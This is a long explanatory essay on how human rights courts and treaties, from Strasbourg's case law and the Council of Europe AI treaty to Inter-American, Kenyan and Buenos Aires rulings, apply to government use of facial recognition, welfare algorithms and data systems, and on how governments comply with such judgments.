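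More cases are likely. At the seminar Marko Bošnjak, then the Court's president, said that several interesting applications on new technologies were pending, but he did not identify them. His successor, Mattias Guyomar, said more generally on 20 November 2026 that courts must keep the human being at the centre and protect people from arbitrariness, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *President delivers closing remarks at conference on digital justice and fundamental rights* (2026).

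Older judgments unrelated to AI offer the best clues to how the European Court of Human Rights might handle opaque software. The Court's registry collected some of them in *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a non-binding background paper for the seminar. According to the paper, the Court will probably decide AI cases under the European standards that exist when it examines them. A standard adopted after the events in a case could therefore still influence the result.

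One of these older judgments suggests how to prove bias without examining the model itself. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), schools gave all children the same tests, and the applicants used statistics to show that a disproportionate number of Roma children ended up in special schools for children with mental disabilities. The Grand Chamber found at least a danger that the tests were biased, because their designers had the majority population in mind, and held that the system was discriminatory. Members of a group that a welfare algorithm flags unusually often could use the same kind of evidence, provided that someone has recorded which groups it flags.

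*Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) concerned a man whom Turkish courts had convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because he had used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. The Grand Chamber found the trial unfair, partly because the courts had not dealt with vital questions about the ByLock evidence. A court that convicts someone based on a facial recognition match, and ignores the defence's questions about the match's reliability, would risk the same finding.

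The third example, *I. v. Finland* (2008), concerns records. A nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at her hospital had read her medical file. She could not find out from the hospital's system who had opened it, so she could not obtain compensation. The Court held that Finland had violated Article 8. In *Glukhin*, the missing record counted in the applicant's favour. Based on these two judgments, applicants have a good argument that police must log each use of facial recognition, although the Court has not yet said so.

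## The Council of Europe's AI treaty as a guide for judges, 2024–2026

Applicants who want police to log each use of facial recognition can find support in the AI treaty. Article 14 requires governments to ensure that records exist of AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and of how authorities use them. A protester arrested after a face match could cite this duty in Strasbourg as evidence that states now regard such records as a basic safeguard. The government would reply that the treaty is vague and not yet in force. Both points are correct, so the judges would have to decide how much weight to give a text that many governments have signed but hardly any have ratified.

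### Duties that match Convention questions

The Council of Europe treaty covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to its explanatory report, this leaves out simpler software that only follows rules written by people. Passenger screening based on criteria that officials wrote might therefore fall outside the treaty, although the EU's Court of Justice thought it intrusive enough to need strict conditions.

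Suppose a city uses a model to decide which families its social workers should inspect, and a mother complains to the European Court of Human Rights after an intrusive visit. She could rely on the Convention's Article 8 on private and family life, Article 13 on effective national remedies, and Article 14, which prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights. The table shows where the AI treaty's duties could help her. The left column uses the AI treaty's article numbers, and its Articles 8 and 14 are unrelated to the Convention's.

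| Duty in the AI treaty | Question it could help answer under the Convention |
|---|---|
| Transparency and oversight (Article 8) | Article 8: could she foresee how the city would use the model, and did anyone supervise it? |
| Accountability (Article 9) | Article 13: which authority has to answer for a mistake? |
| Equality (Article 10) | Article 14: does the model single out some groups, and did the city check? |
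| Privacy and data protection (Article 11) | Article 8: did the city have proper safeguards for her family's data? |
| Reliability (Article 12) | Article 8: does the model work well enough to be necessary? |
| Remedies (Article 14) | Article 13: could she get enough information to contest the decision? |
| Procedural safeguards (Article 15) | Articles 8 and 13: did she know about the model, and could she respond? |
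| Risk and impact management (Article 16) | Article 8: did the city look for foreseeable harm before and during use? |

The explanatory report itself links accountability to the Convention's rules on violations and remedies, equality to Article 14, and privacy to Article 8. Judges who used the treaty this way would be following links its drafters had already made.

The duty to manage risks would fill the largest gap in the Strasbourg surveillance cases, the lack of any express requirement to test software. Article 16 of the AI treaty requires governments to provide for monitoring and documenting risks and, where appropriate, for testing systems before their first use and after significant changes. The mother could ask for the city's test results and, if there were none, name the exact precaution the city had left out.

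Much of the other useful detail is in the treaty's explanatory report. Stoyanova (2025) points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty does not mention explainability, but the report treats it as part of transparency. Explainability means being able to explain, in understandable terms, why a system produced a particular result. In sensitive fields such as border control and criminal justice, the explanation could be a list of the factors the system uses. For the mother, such a list might reveal that the model counts any past report by a neighbour against a family.

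However, the duty to explain is "subject to technical feasibility", which could exempt the systems whose results most need explaining. By contrast, the EU's Court of Justice treated the lack of an explanation as a reason not to use self-learning software in passenger screening.

The Council of Europe's report is more helpful on bias. It lists several sources: the developers' own stereotypes, unrepresentative training data, the setting in which people use the system, and the human tendency to trust a machine's answer without questioning it. The last would help the mother if the city argued that a social worker, rather than the model, had decided to visit her. She could reply that the drafters had warned against assuming that people properly check a system's output.

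According to its opening lines, the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Judges could still use it. In *S. and Marper*, the most specific guidance came from non-binding recommendations.

### What the drafters removed

The treaty could have been much more useful to people like the mother. A committee that studied the idea of a treaty for the Council of Europe reported in December 2020 that existing human rights were too general to settle many questions about AI, and suggested spelling out what each right covers. It also discussed a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad principles and leaves the details to governments. The committee reasoned that detailed rules might be premature or obstruct innovation, and that more states would accept a looser text.

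Governments chose the framework convention. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations as observers, along with 68 representatives of civil society and industry. But the drafting group met privately. Stoyanova reports criticism that the involvement of states such as the US weakened the safeguards and led to civil society groups being excluded.

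She compared the drafts that the negotiators published between June 2022 and December 2023 with the final text. The early drafts contained:

- a right of access to relevant records, a right to human review and a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system
- rules that applied whether a public body or a private company ran the system
- bans on systems that posed unacceptable risks
- a requirement that any AI in the public sector have a legal basis, and that authorities first consider whether it is necessary and proportionate

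None of these survived in that form. The final text replaces the right to know, for example, with a provision that governments "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are notified when they are interacting with AI. It replaces the bans with a requirement that governments assess whether they need any.

The loss of the public sector requirement matters most for Article 8 of the Convention, because the requirement repeated the questions judges ask under that article. Stoyanova infers that the drafters at first assumed every use of AI by an authority interferes with human rights, so the authority would always have to justify it. The next draft applied the requirement only to systems "substantially informing" a decision, and the draft of July 2023 dropped it. The final treaty covers systems that could interfere with human rights. In Strasbourg, the mother would therefore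 still have to show that the city had interfered with her rights before the city had to justify anything. An inspection of her home would clearly count as an interference, but a high score that nobody acted on might not.

A government could also use these deletions against her by arguing that states had considered a right to human review and rejected it, so there was no common ground for reading one into the Convention. The judges reasoned somewhat like this in *Soering*, where an optional protocol on the death penalty suggested that states wanted to change the rule by agreement.

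The argument is weaker here because nobody outside the negotiations can show why the right was dropped. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in 2025, the secretariat told her that they were not public. European governments may have wanted the right and given it up to keep other countries in the negotiations. A court looking for agreement on human review should start with the modernised text of Convention 108, in which European governments accepted a similar right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having one's views considered.

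### What the final text leaves to governments

A government need not apply the AI treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It is therefore of little direct use in cases like those about British and Swedish bulk interception or the French intelligence algorithms. It does cover ordinary policing, which according to the explanatory report, reproduced on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, includes preventing crime and threats to public security unless national security is at stake. Police cameras on a Cardiff shopping street would be covered, but an anti-extremism unit looking for a protester might try to rely on the national security exclusion.

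The treaty excludes national security activities on the understanding that they respect international human rights law, so a government cannot treat the exclusion as permission to ignore that law. According to the treaty's explanatory report, any interference must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. This is essentially the test under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A person watched by an intelligence service therefore loses the protection of the treaty's more detailed duties but keeps her claim under the European Convention.

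If a private company acts on behalf of a public authority, the treaty's duties apply in full, so the city could not escape them by buying its model as a service. For all other companies, governments only have to "address risks and impacts". They may do this by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by taking other appropriate measures, including voluntary ones. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures. An applicant who claims that Ukraine failed to protect her from a company's system would struggle to show that Ukraine had accepted any particular duty towards her.

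The treaty's wording gives governments discretion throughout. They must "adopt or maintain" measures, so an existing law may be enough. Guidance, circulars and industry agreements can also count, according to the explanatory report. Under Article 12, governments are to promote reliability rather than ensure it.

Stoyanova finds a less obvious weakness in the AI treaty's articles on remedies and procedural safeguards, which apply only when a system significantly affects human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such threshold. It entitles a person to a remedy even when an authority's interference with a right was minor, although a serious interference may call for a stronger procedure. Judges who borrowed the AI treaty's duties would need to drop the threshold, or the newer treaty would reduce the protection that people already have.

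### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's register entry for the Council of Europe's AI treaty listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU had ratified the treaty on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). In June, the Council of Europe (2026) welcomed Albania, the most recent signatory, as the twenty-first.

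The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU's ratification does not count toward the three because the EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. Even if they and one more had arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not have come into force until April 2027.

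Fifteen of the signatories are members of the Council of Europe, but none is an EU country. Their absence has a legal explanation. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission argued that the treaty overlaps so much with the EU's AI Act that only the EU, rather than its member states, has the power to join it. The Commission would let the 27 member states join as well only if the EU failed to secure 27 votes in the treaty's Conference of the Parties. Until then, the three missing ratifications must come from the nineteen members of the Council of Europe outside the EU. Of these, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed.

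A government would say that one party has ratified the treaty, while an applicant would say that 42 of the 46 states bound by the Convention have either signed it or belong to an organisation that has ratified it. The applicant's figure fairly measures how many European governments have endorsed the text in some form. But a signature does not commit a government to ratify, and none of the fifteen signatories has done so in more than two years.

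### Using a treaty that is not in force

Under *Demir and Baykara*, the Strasbourg Court can use the AI treaty even though few states have ratified it, provided that the treaty helps to show common ground in a precise area. Ziller, a legal scholar whom Stoyanova cites, expects the Court to use the treaty as an interpretative document. Judge Bårdsen expects the Court to consider any emerging consensus, which also suggests that the Court will use the treaty.

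The treaty's vagueness is a more serious obstacle. The agreement that authorities should document and test their systems is fairly precise, but Article 7's requirement that they respect human dignity and individual autonomy is vague. Stoyanova thinks even this principle could sometimes support a right not to deal with an AI system, but judges would have to supply almost all of the reasoning themselves.

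The treaty also refers judges back to their own case law. Its drafters kept the principles general because they assumed that existing human rights law was detailed enough to show how to apply them. Stoyanova doubts this, since human rights law on AI is still developing. She expects the treaty and human rights law to develop together, with each used to interpret the other. That can work where one of them is already specific, but where neither is, the treaty gives a judge no further guidance on what Article 8 requires of a model.

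### The climate precedent

A climate case from 2024 suggests that judges can nevertheless turn a loose treaty into specific duties. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. They said this endangered them because older women are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. The Convention does not mention the climate or the environment.

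The Grand Chamber held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8. It used climate treaties and scientific reports to define a positive obligation under the Convention, though it said it had no authority to enforce the treaties as such. States must adopt and apply rules capable of limiting the harmful effects of climate change. In principle, they must aim for net zero emissions within about three decades.

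The judges then listed what they would check. A state should set a timetable and either a carbon budget (a limit on its total remaining emissions) or an equivalent. It should also set intermediate targets, keep them up to date and show with evidence whether it is meeting them. Switzerland had no carbon budget or equivalent and had missed its own 2020 target.

This went well beyond the text of the Paris Agreement, which lets each country decide its own contribution and does not require a carbon budget. The judges reconciled their list with that freedom by giving states a narrow margin of appreciation on whether to pursue the necessary cuts and a wide one on how to achieve them.

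A court could treat AI in the same way. It could give the city little choice about whether to assess the model's risks, test it and keep records, but more choice about which tests to use. This would suit judges who cannot assess a model themselves, because they would check for documents rather than decide how accurate the model should be. It would also fit how courts normally apply positive obligations. Stoyanova notes that a state does not violate human rights law whenever harm occurs, since judges also ask what the authorities knew and could reasonably have done. A city that had never tested its model would struggle to argue that it had acted reasonably.

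The comparison has limits. All 46 states had ratified the Paris Agreement, while no state has ratified the AI treaty. The judges in the climate case could also rely on decades of work by the UN's scientific panel, which had calculated how much the world could still emit. There is no comparable figure for how often a model may wrongly trigger a social work visit to a family. The climate judgment was also controversial. Judge Eicke, elected for the United Kingdom, dissented because he thought the majority had created a new right that neither the Convention nor the Court's case law supported.

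The same case is less encouraging about who may complain. The judges rejected the four women's individual complaints because climate change had not affected them severely enough to give them victim status. They let the association proceed, relying partly on the Aarhus Convention, even though several member states have not joined it. That environmental treaty gives campaign groups a role in court. But the judges justified this by the special features of climate change, so a digital rights group that wants to challenge the city's model without a named victim cannot count on the same treatment.

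### The EU's AI Act as evidence of agreement

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose provisions take effect in stages, supplies much of the precision that the treaty lacks. It applies directly in 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states. For systems it classifies as high-risk, it requires risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. An applicant trying to prove common ground on logging could cite a rule that is law in a majority of the states. This kind of evidence narrowed the United Kingdom's margin of appreciation in *S. and Marper*.

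A government outside the EU would object that the AI Act is one decision by one organisation rather than 27 separate decisions, and that nineteen Council of Europe states took no part in it. Norway made a similar point in *Big Brother Watch*, and the judges did not adopt the stricter surveillance rules of the EU's court in Luxembourg. But the objection is weaker for the AI Act, because the applicant would be citing legislation as evidence of what states accept, rather than asking one court to follow another.

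The EU AI Act's exceptions could also count as evidence of what states accept. The Act lists sensitive areas, such as asylum, in which AI systems are normally classed as high-risk. But under Article 6(3), a system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Stoyanova considers these exceptions so ambiguous that they undermine the whole classification. An immigration office might say that its software only summarises asylum files, even if the officer who decides reads nothing but the summaries.

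The exceptions do not apply to systems that profile people, so a model that scores individual families would not qualify for them if it fell within one of the listed areas. The AI treaty has no risk categories. Stoyanova argues that this does not necessarily make it weaker than the Act, since a government cannot avoid its duties by disputing a system's risk category. That is true, but the treaty's duties are also much less demanding than the Act's.

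The treaty and the EU's AI Act would be more persuasive together than either alone. The Act shows detailed agreement among 27 states, and the treaty adds looser agreement among fifteen more. The European Commission proposed that the EU implement the treaty exclusively through the Act and other EU law, so judges could treat the Act's rules on records and testing as one accepted way of implementing it. This argument would not work for intelligence agencies, because the Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

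### When a weak standard helps the government

Governments can cite the treaty too. The city might tell the judges that it had followed the treaty's principles and a national code of practice, and that it could hardly have violated the Convention by doing what European states had agreed. If the judges accepted this argument, the treaty would make it harder for people to complain about AI, even though it was meant to protect them.

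The city's argument conflicts with Article 21 of the treaty, which provides that nothing in the treaty limits the human rights people have under national law or other international agreements. Article 22 leaves governments free to give wider protection. The argument is also circular, because Article 4 requires governments to ensure that AI activities are consistent with their human rights obligations, so a government that has violated the Convention by using AI has not complied with the treaty either.

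These articles settle how to read the treaty, but not how the Strasbourg Court will use it as evidence. A government could concede that the treaty does not limit the Convention, but still argue that states agreed to require testing only "where appropriate" and therefore have no common ground on anything stricter. On that argument, the margin of appreciation would be wide enough to cover a decision not to test the model. Staes found that the instruments judges reject are usually the stricter ones, which gives some reason to worry about this argument.

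States negotiated the AI treaty as a minimum that countries on several continents could accept, and the European Commission called it "a common minimum standard". A minimum shows what nearly everyone accepts, but not that European states disagree about anything more demanding. To find out whether they do, judges would have to look at national laws, the modernised Convention 108 and the AI Act.

EU governments can also cite *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), in which the Grand Chamber held that it would presume a state had respected the Convention if the state had merely carried out EU obligations that left it no choice. This presumption should seldom apply to AI, because the AI Act regulates the systems that authorities use but does not generally require them to use any. A city that decides to use AI to score families has therefore made its own choice and must defend it.

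### The 2026 Handbook

The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with some of the treaty's gaps by starting from the Convention instead. The Steering Committee for Human Rights, a body of government representatives, wrote it mainly for officials who may know little about human rights law or AI. The handbook explains general principles, then goes through eight areas of government: justice, policing, border control, democratic processes, healthcare, welfare, education and employment. For each, it describes how authorities use AI and which rights are at stake, and gives examples of good practice.

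The Handbook states that the Convention sets basic standards even in areas the AI treaty does not cover and for states that have not joined it. Officials therefore cannot treat the AI treaty's national security exclusion, or their government's failure to ratify the treaty, as permission to use AI as they like.

The Handbook does not bind the Strasbourg Court, and it expressly avoids predicting the outcome of future cases. Judges could cite it, as they cited the guidelines on facial recognition in *Glukhin*, but they would have little reason to treat it as a new standard because it explains their own case law.

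The Council of Europe's Handbook may be more useful in cases about positive obligations, as evidence of what governments knew. It has sections on how AI can threaten privacy, equality and access to a remedy. If a city started in 2027 to score families with a model it hadn't checked for bias, its government would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem, because its own representatives sat on the committee that described it.

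## Courts outside Europe, 2017–2026

Courts outside Europe also have to apply old rights to new databases and cameras. The most ambitious borrowing comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in Costa Rica, which hears cases under the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969. Article 11 protects private life, but the treaty, like the European Convention on Human Rights, has no data protection clause.

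### The lawyers' files in Colombia

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided *Members of the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective v. Colombia* in October 2023. In the 1990s, the police and army kept intelligence files on several members of the collective, a group of human rights lawyers. Between 2003 and 2005, a special unit of Colombia's intelligence agency, the DAS, followed members, intercepted their communications and monitored the cases they were arguing.

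For two decades the lawyers asked presidents and other officials for the information the state held on them. They saw some documents through a 1999 official inquiry and later criminal investigations, but never the full files. When the judges asked for the files in 2023, the defence ministry replied that it had no information about intelligence work on the lawyers, despite what the 1999 inquiry had reported. Colombia also said the archives of the DAS, which it had abolished in 2011, were in such poor condition that it could not pick out the lawyers' data.

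The judges held that the lawyers had a right to informational self-determination, which they derived from three articles of the American Convention. They reasoned, drawing partly on the Court's 2017 advisory opinion on gender identity, that private life under Article 11 includes a person's freedom to decide how much others know about her. The Court had already recognised in a 2006 case against Chile that Article 13, on freedom of expression, includes a right to request information held by the state. Article 25 guarantees a simple and effective remedy in court, so a judge must be able to enforce the new right.

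The judges took its content from specialised instruments. They used the definition of personal data in a set of principles by the legal committee of the Organization of American States. They also relied on a UN list of good practices for intelligence services, the EU Charter and the GDPR, and cited Convention 108 in footnotes. From these they concluded that people are entitled to:

- know what data the state holds on them, where the data came from, what they are for and who else receives them
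- have mistakes corrected
- have data deleted if the state has no lawful reason to keep them
- object to processing that harms them
- receive their data in a machine-readable format where possible

The last of these is the GDPR's right to data portability, which is useful for changing email providers but an odd right to claim against an intelligence agency.

None of the European instruments bound Colombia. But the judges also listed eighteen states under their jurisdiction whose constitutions or statutes recognised the right in some form, usually without naming it, and the list included Colombia's own constitution. They also quoted the highest courts of eight countries. This was much stronger evidence of agreement than a few foreign treaties would have been, and it left Colombia poorly placed to repeat Turkey's objection in *Demir and Baykara*.

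The EJIL: Talk! post *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination* calls the judgment an inflection point. The Strasbourg Court protects many of the same interests under the right to private life, so the judgment's specific list of entitlements matters more than the new right's name. A woman flagged by a welfare model could use that list to find and correct a wrong income figure. However, the list omits the GDPR's right to information about the logic of automated decisions, so she might still not learn why the model flagged her.

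### A judge for every interception

On surveillance, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights quoted the Strasbourg Court's judgments in *Klass*, *Zakharov* and *Big Brother Watch* for the view that control by a judge is desirable in principle. The Strasbourg Court allows another independent body to approve bulk interception, but the Inter-American Court held that only a judge may authorise surveillance of communications. Intelligence agencies also need a judge's authorisation to obtain location data or IP addresses, or to search non-public databases for information on particular people.

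The judges also required agencies to log each stage of their work and, where possible, to record the techniques they use to process personal data. They cited the UN good practices and the EU's 2016 policing directive in support of the second requirement. An agency that ran a machine-learning model over its files would have to record doing so, which the Strasbourg Court has not yet required. The body supervising the agency must have technical knowledge and direct access to the data.

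EFF argues that these safeguards are a baseline for all digital surveillance by the state, although the case concerned intelligence work. In *New historic judgment*, Privacy International welcomed the ruling but thought the Court could have gone further in condemning mass surveillance. The Court required judicial approval for large-scale surveillance but did not rule it out.

### Orders that reached beyond the lawyers

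The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2024) ruled against Colombia on access to the files because the country's 2013 intelligence law kept them secret for 30 years, extendable by 15, and gave the people in them no procedure for seeing or correcting their data. The court ordered the government to sort the DAS archives and let the lawyers see their data. It also gave the government two years to amend the 2013 law and a 2017 decree, revise its intelligence manuals and train its intelligence staff. The court notified the parties of the judgment on 18 March 2024, so that period ended in March 2026.

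Colombia must also create a procedure for anyone to request their data in intelligence files. Until it does, officials must handle requests under the standards in the judgment. They cannot refuse a request on the basis that Colombia has no rule yet, because the Court requires every national authority to apply the American Convention as the Court interprets it.

Some of the compensation is open to people whom nobody had identified when the case ended. If other members of the collective or their relatives discover from the archives that the DAS spied on them too, they have six months to claim, and the state then has a year to pay. In *Zakharov*, by contrast, the Strasbourg judges awarded no damages even to the man who brought the case. An order like the Colombian one would suit a case about a secret algorithm well, since most of the people the algorithm flagged would learn of it only after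 someone else had won.

The judges refused to treat the collective itself as a victim, because the American Convention protects only human beings. They also refused to order Colombia to publish its intelligence manuals.

### Fingerprints in Mauritius

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 17 forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. The Committee had already said in a 1988 commentary on that article that states must keep personal data from unauthorised people, so it had less need than the Inter-American judges to draw on outside sources.

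Maharajah Madhewoo objected to Mauritius's identity card, which stored its holder's fingerprints on a chip. Mauritians who did not comply risked a fine of 100,000 rupees (about $2,325). He took the case as far as the Privy Council, the country's final court of appeal, which ruled in *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius and Another* (2016). He then complained to the UN.

The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation in March 2021, with two members dissenting. According to its press release, *Storing biometric data on identity cards violates privacy* (2021), there were not enough guarantees that the data on the card would be secure. Biometric Update's *UN finds storing biometric data on Mauritius ID cards violates privacy* reports that Mauritius had given the Committee too little information about its protective measures, and that the Committee asked it to review its grounds for storing fingerprints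 on the cards. The Committee thus counted the lack of information against the state, much as the court in The Hague did over SyRI, and did not require Madhewoo to show that anyone had stolen his fingerprints.

The weakness of this route is that the Committee's "views" do not bind states as a judgment would, although states should consider them in good faith. The United States and Japan, which have both signed the AI treaty, also do not allow individuals to complain to the Committee, and the United States has not joined the American Convention either. People in both countries depend on their national courts.

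### Kenya's missing assessment

National courts can act faster and with more force. Kenya's government planned to issue a digital identity card, the Huduma card, linked to a national database. Vellum's *What next for Huduma Cards* reports that the High Court had already ruled the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates unconstitutional and made the rest of the project conditional on better rules. In November 2020 the government announced the rollout anyway. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai sued within days because nobody had carried out a data protection impact assessment.

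In *Republic v Joe Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), Justice Ngaah ruled for the applicants. Section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The government had collected much of the data in early 2019, months before Parliament passed the Act, but the judge applied the Act retrospectively, according to Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems*. He reasoned that the constitution had protected privacy since 2010 and that the Act merely put that right into practice.

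This resembles borrowing, because the judge used a new, detailed standard to decide what the state should have done under an older right. It was easier to justify than most borrowing because Kenya's Parliament had itself adopted the standard, in terms close to the GDPR's. Applying it retrospectively is more debatable, since officials could not have followed the procedure before it existed, although they could have followed it before issuing the cards.

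In *R v. Joe Mucheru and 2 others*, the judge quashed the nationwide rollout and ordered an impact assessment. He also stopped the second phase of registration until the government complied with the Act, according to the legal database CYRILLA. British judges had also faulted an impact assessment in the *Bridges* case, but there the police force had written one and could carry on after improving it, whereas Kenya's government had not written one.

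By then the government had spent 10 billion shillings, about $90 million, and issued more than 10 million cards, Biometric Update reports. The order required only an assessment, so the government could still lawfully issue the cards after completing one. The High Court later paused the successor scheme, Maisha Namba, because it too lacked an assessment, according to a University of Copenhagen newsletter, *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*.

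### Inside the Buenos Aires cameras

The city of Buenos Aires introduced facial recognition in 2019 to find fugitives. Police could lawfully use it only to look for people on a national wanted list or named in a court order. The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a digital rights group, challenged the system, and other organisations joined the case.

The evidence was much worse than anything in the European facial recognition cases. City police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, according to CELS (2023), one of the organisations involved. In April 2022 Judge Gallardo suspended the system. According to Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*, an expert examination that July found hundreds of deleted records and records of 15,459 people who were not on the wanted list. The city then had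 Gallardo removed from the case.

His replacement, Judge Liberatori, ruled in September 2022 that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally. According to the law firm Marval, in *Buenos Aires Face Recognition System Declared Unconstitutional* (2022), she found that the city had skipped legal safeguards, and she allowed further use only if oversight bodies were working properly. The city's appeal court upheld her ruling in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023).

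The expert examination is the part of the Buenos Aires case most useful for questions about AI. The experts looked at how officials had used the facial recognition system and found things that its written rules would never have revealed. In *Glukhin*, by contrast, the judges had to infer that police had used the technology at all, and in *Thompson* they relied on a police summary of a laboratory test. The Buenos Aires experts learned less about the software, and Gallardo could not establish who had supplied the algorithm. Costa's *Sistema de reconocimiento facial de prófugos* criticises the appeal ruling for leaving out how the city bought the software and the problem of professional secrecy.

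Those omissions mattered when the city wanted to switch the cameras back on. Biometric Update reports in *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* that a court kept them off in February 2024 because the parties could not agree on how to audit the technology. This is a stronger response to opacity than asking whether a test exists, because the city cannot use the cameras while the dispute continues. It also gives the claimants considerable power to keep a system off by disputing each proposed audit, so a court would eventually have to decide what kind of audit is sufficient.

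### Who can sue, and how long it takes

Individuals in the Americas must petition the Inter-American Commission, which decides whether to refer their case to the regional court. The Colombian lawyers petitioned in April 2001, the Commission referred their case in July 2020, and the judgment came more than 22 years after the petition, whereas the Kenyan claimants won in under a year. An algorithm challenged in a case as slow as the Colombian one would be obsolete long before the judgment.

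Kenya's constitution lets people sue in the public interest without showing that they are victims themselves, as Strasbourg requires. The Buenos Aires groups could also argue on behalf of residents generally. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*, considers the 2022 ruling one of very few anywhere to treat privacy as a collective right as well as an individual one. A court that takes this view can count everyone the cameras scan when it weighs the harm to privacy, which the judges in *Bridges* declined to do. But in March 2022 the city's highest court narrowly refused to hear a separate challenge to the facial recognition law in the abstract, a decision the Association for Civil Rights (ADC) complained about in *A missed opportunity to debate facial recognition in CABA* (2022).

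The Inter-American bodies have begun to discuss AI by name. The Colombian judgment cites a UN report on AI and privacy in a footnote about children, and the Inter-American Commission has held a regional hearing on AI and human rights. *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, by the digital rights group TEDIC, describes the hearing. Hearings only gather views, but governments in the region can also ask the Inter-American Court for an advisory opinion without any dispute. Argentina asked for one about care for dependants in 2023, and the Court answered in *Advisory Opinion 31 of 2025*. A government could ask about AI in the same way, before anyone discovers that an algorithm has harmed them.

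## What governments did after losing, 2008–2026

The Strasbourg Court cannot order officials to stop using a system, as national judges in Kenya and Buenos Aires could. What happens after a judgment therefore depends on the government that lost and the other governments that supervise it. Since 2008, the results have ranged from the deletion of more than a million DNA profiles to no response.

### How governments supervise one another

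A government normally has six months after a judgment becomes final to send the Committee of Ministers an action plan. The plan covers what the state will do for the applicant, such as paying compensation or destroying a file, and what it will change to prevent the same violation happening to others. The Committee uses the term "leading case" for a judgment that reveals a new problem. It puts the most urgent and complex cases under enhanced supervision, and government representatives debate some of them at quarterly meetings.

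When the Committee is satisfied, it closes the case. According to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026), the Committee closed 949 cases in 2025, including 194 leading ones. But 526 leading cases against current member states had been open for more than five years, about 45% of the total. An open case does not necessarily mean the government is refusing to comply, since some reforms are slow and expensive.

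If a government stalls, the Committee can set deadlines and then adopt an interim resolution, which is a formal public rebuke. After that, it can ask the Court to rule that the state has failed to comply. It had made two such requests by the end of 2025. In the first case, Azerbaijan released the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov in 2018, while the Court was still considering the request. In the second, the Court ruled in 2022 that Turkey had failed to comply with its judgment on the imprisoned philanthropist Osman Kavala. The Committee discussed Kavala's case at every meeting in 2025, but Turkey still had not released him.

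The last resort is to expel the state from the Council of Europe, but people there then lose the Court's protection. The member states expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine, not for ignoring judgments.

The Committee consists of diplomats advised by a department of lawyers. They can check whether a parliament has passed a law, but they have no laboratory for testing software. Outside groups can partly fill this gap by sending evidence, as the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union did in its *Communication under Rule 9.2 of the Rules of the Committee of Ministers* (2022). The Committee received 207 such submissions from civil society in 2025. A group that had measured a welfare model's errors before and after a judgment could use this procedure to show that the model had not improved.

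### Practices that stopped, at least in part

The clearest success followed *S. and Marper*, though it took the United Kingdom almost five years. The Labour government first proposed keeping unconvicted people's DNA profiles for up to twelve years, and in 2010 Parliament approved a general limit of six years. A new coalition government dropped that scheme before it took effect and, in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, adopted rules closer to Scotland's.

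Under the 2012 Act, police in England and Wales must normally delete the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people who are not convicted. If police charged the person with a serious offence, they can keep the records for three years, and a court can add two more. By the time the rules took effect in October 2013, the authorities had removed more than 1.7 million profiles from the national database.

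This judgment was unusually easy to carry out because the police could identify the records they had to delete, and anyone with access to the database could count what remained. The coalition also wanted the change and had promised it in its founding agreement.

The Act let the police keep the DNA of convicted adults indefinitely, however minor the offence. That was consistent with *S. and Marper*, which concerned people without convictions. But in *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the Court unanimously found a violation in the case of a man from Northern Ireland convicted of drink-driving in 2008. The police could keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely, regardless of the seriousness of his offence and with no real possibility of review. The Court also noted that police could apply facial recognition to the photograph.

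The Council of Europe's *Indicative work programme 2026* (2026) lists the *Gaughran* group of cases for December 2026, nearly seven years after the judgment. A government can therefore comply with a ruling about one group of people and wait for the next group to sue.

The Dutch government did not appeal against the SyRI judgment of 2020, and it abandoned the system. But Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, reported in December 2022 that the authorities had kept using a slightly adapted version in poor neighbourhoods.

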